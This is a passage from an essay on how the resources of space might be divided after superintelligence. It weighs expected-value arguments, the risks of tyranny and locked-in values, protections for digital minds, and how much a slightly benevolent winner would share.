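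People who think that good outcomes have a ceiling have more reason to divide resources. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people and suggests that nobody would give it up for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction and a small chance of something better. Bad outcomes don't seem to level off in the same way, since a hell ten times as large is plausibly ten times as bad. Suppose that a decent government could achieve 90 of a possible 100 units of value with half of the universe, while a cruel one would produce −50 with the other half. Division is then worth 40, while an even contest for the whole universe is worth 0, the average of 100 and −100. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness could justify a permanent hell would still prefer the contest, because it might prevent one.

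The example assumes that the decent side would stay decent. Forethought warns that even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. A plan to defeat every tyrant could therefore create one with no rivals. Giving shares directly to individuals would avoid handing a fifth or a half of the universe to one ruler, but a government that controlled its citizens could easily take their shares.

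Another reply is to limit what owners may do with their resources. If colonies are much easier to defend than to attack, neighbours could not stop a cruel ruler once he was established, which is why Forethought wants an enforcer aboard every probe. Even if only one galaxy in a million had a ruler who tortured people, that would be about 4,000 of the four billion galaxies that the fastest probes could reach. A ruler who wanted only wealth or security would give up little by accepting a ban on torture, so a ban might be easier to negotiate than democracy, though a ruler who wanted to be cruel would have much more reason to refuse it.

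A ban on torture would still permit a great deal of oppression. A ruler could censor books, forbid people to leave and raise children to worship him. Banning all of this would require a much more powerful enforcer, which could itself become oppressive. In one of Forethought's examples, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent worse through its authoritarian control. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without that government and 95 with it. Limits on use should therefore cover the worst abuses and leave people free in most other ways.

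Dividing resources early could also preserve moral errors that nobody yet recognises. *The most important thing we'll ever do* warns that whoever reaches space first will control vast resources and may lock in present values. If the stars had been divided in 1800 under the laws of the time, enslaved people would have received nothing, and many wives' shares would have gone to their husbands. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space, and treaties that lapse unless the parties renew them. These measures would protect a future majority that had come to recognise such errors. But they would also leave the powerless without an assured share in the meantime, so the moral case for delay is strongest if everyone immediately receives a guaranteed minimum.

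### Where moral reasons and self-interest differ

The table compares the self-interested argument with the moral ones on who receives something, how much they receive, and whether a winner still has a reason to provide it after winning.

| Argument | People without power | Future people | Digital minds | Size of the share | Secure winner still has a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Only if the decider needs them or might join them | Only the decider's own future self | Only if the decider might become one | A floor, or more for a risk-averse contender | No |
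| Risk compensation | Yes | Unclear | Those exposed to the risk | Enough to make up for the risk | Yes |
| Total well-being | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can feel | Whatever produces the most well-being | Yes, but perhaps not to share |
| Priority to the worse off | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can feel | A high floor first | Yes |
| Sufficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have needs | A floor | Yes |
| Common ownership | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Equal shares, or very little on Nozick's reading | Yes |

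A villager with no influence can make a moral claim to a share of resources without offering anything in return. Future people can too, under some arguments. The argument that people should be compensated for risk is hard to extend to those who will exist only if the gamble on superintelligence succeeds, because if it failed they would never be born and so could not be harmed. The utilitarian argument gives future people by far the greatest weight, since nearly everyone who could ever live has not yet been born.

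Digital minds may make up most of those future people. Bostrom and his co-authors estimate that the cosmic endowment could support around 10⁵⁸ of them. They warn of "mind crime", meaning computations that are wrong in themselves because they make a conscious mind suffer. Developers might create such minds by accident while training AI systems, without any sign that the minds were in pain. It also would not always be clear how to treat these minds well, because something that would hurt a human might not hurt a mind built differently. An egoist who expects to become digital has a selfish reason to protect minds like their own, but not minds that are strange or powerless.

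Moral concern for digital minds does not require giving every new mind an equal share of what existing people own. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest requiring anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough resources to support it well. The requirement would protect the new mind and stop its creator from leaving others to support it. It would also let present owners decide how many minds ever exist, which a total utilitarian might find too restrictive.

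The moral reasons for sharing differ most from self-interest after somebody has won. A contender no longer needs insurance once they are safe, but the girl in Azerbaijan still has her needs, and the outcome doesn't change the fact that she faced the risk. A winner can still ignore her, and how much they would give depends on how much they care about other people.

Suppose that a winner has logarithmic utility and gives each of *N* other people's utility a weight *w*, compared with 1 for their own. The winner will then give away the fraction

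*wN / (1 + wN)*.

With ten billion other people, a winner who cares about each one a trillionth as much as about themselves will give away 1 per cent. If they care a ten-billionth as much, they will give away half. Slight benevolence is therefore enough to provide everyone with a generous minimum, but the winner will divide everything equally only if they care about each stranger as much as about themselves. These fractions are the same whatever the size of the prize.

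Moral uncertainty could have a similar effect. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people who are unsure which values are correct could give each plausible value some influence, as if it had seats in a parliament. A winner who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that they owed strangers a decent life could then provide one at trivial cost.

Relying on a single winner remains dangerous if some contenders have no such concern. If one contender in five would give nothing, a contest with one winner has a 20 per cent chance of leaving everyone else with nothing. If ten owners each held a tenth of the resources and their characters were independent, the chance that all ten would give nothing would be about one in ten million. On average, eight would give something, and if each gave 1 per cent of their share, the rest of humanity would receive 0.8 per cent of all resources.
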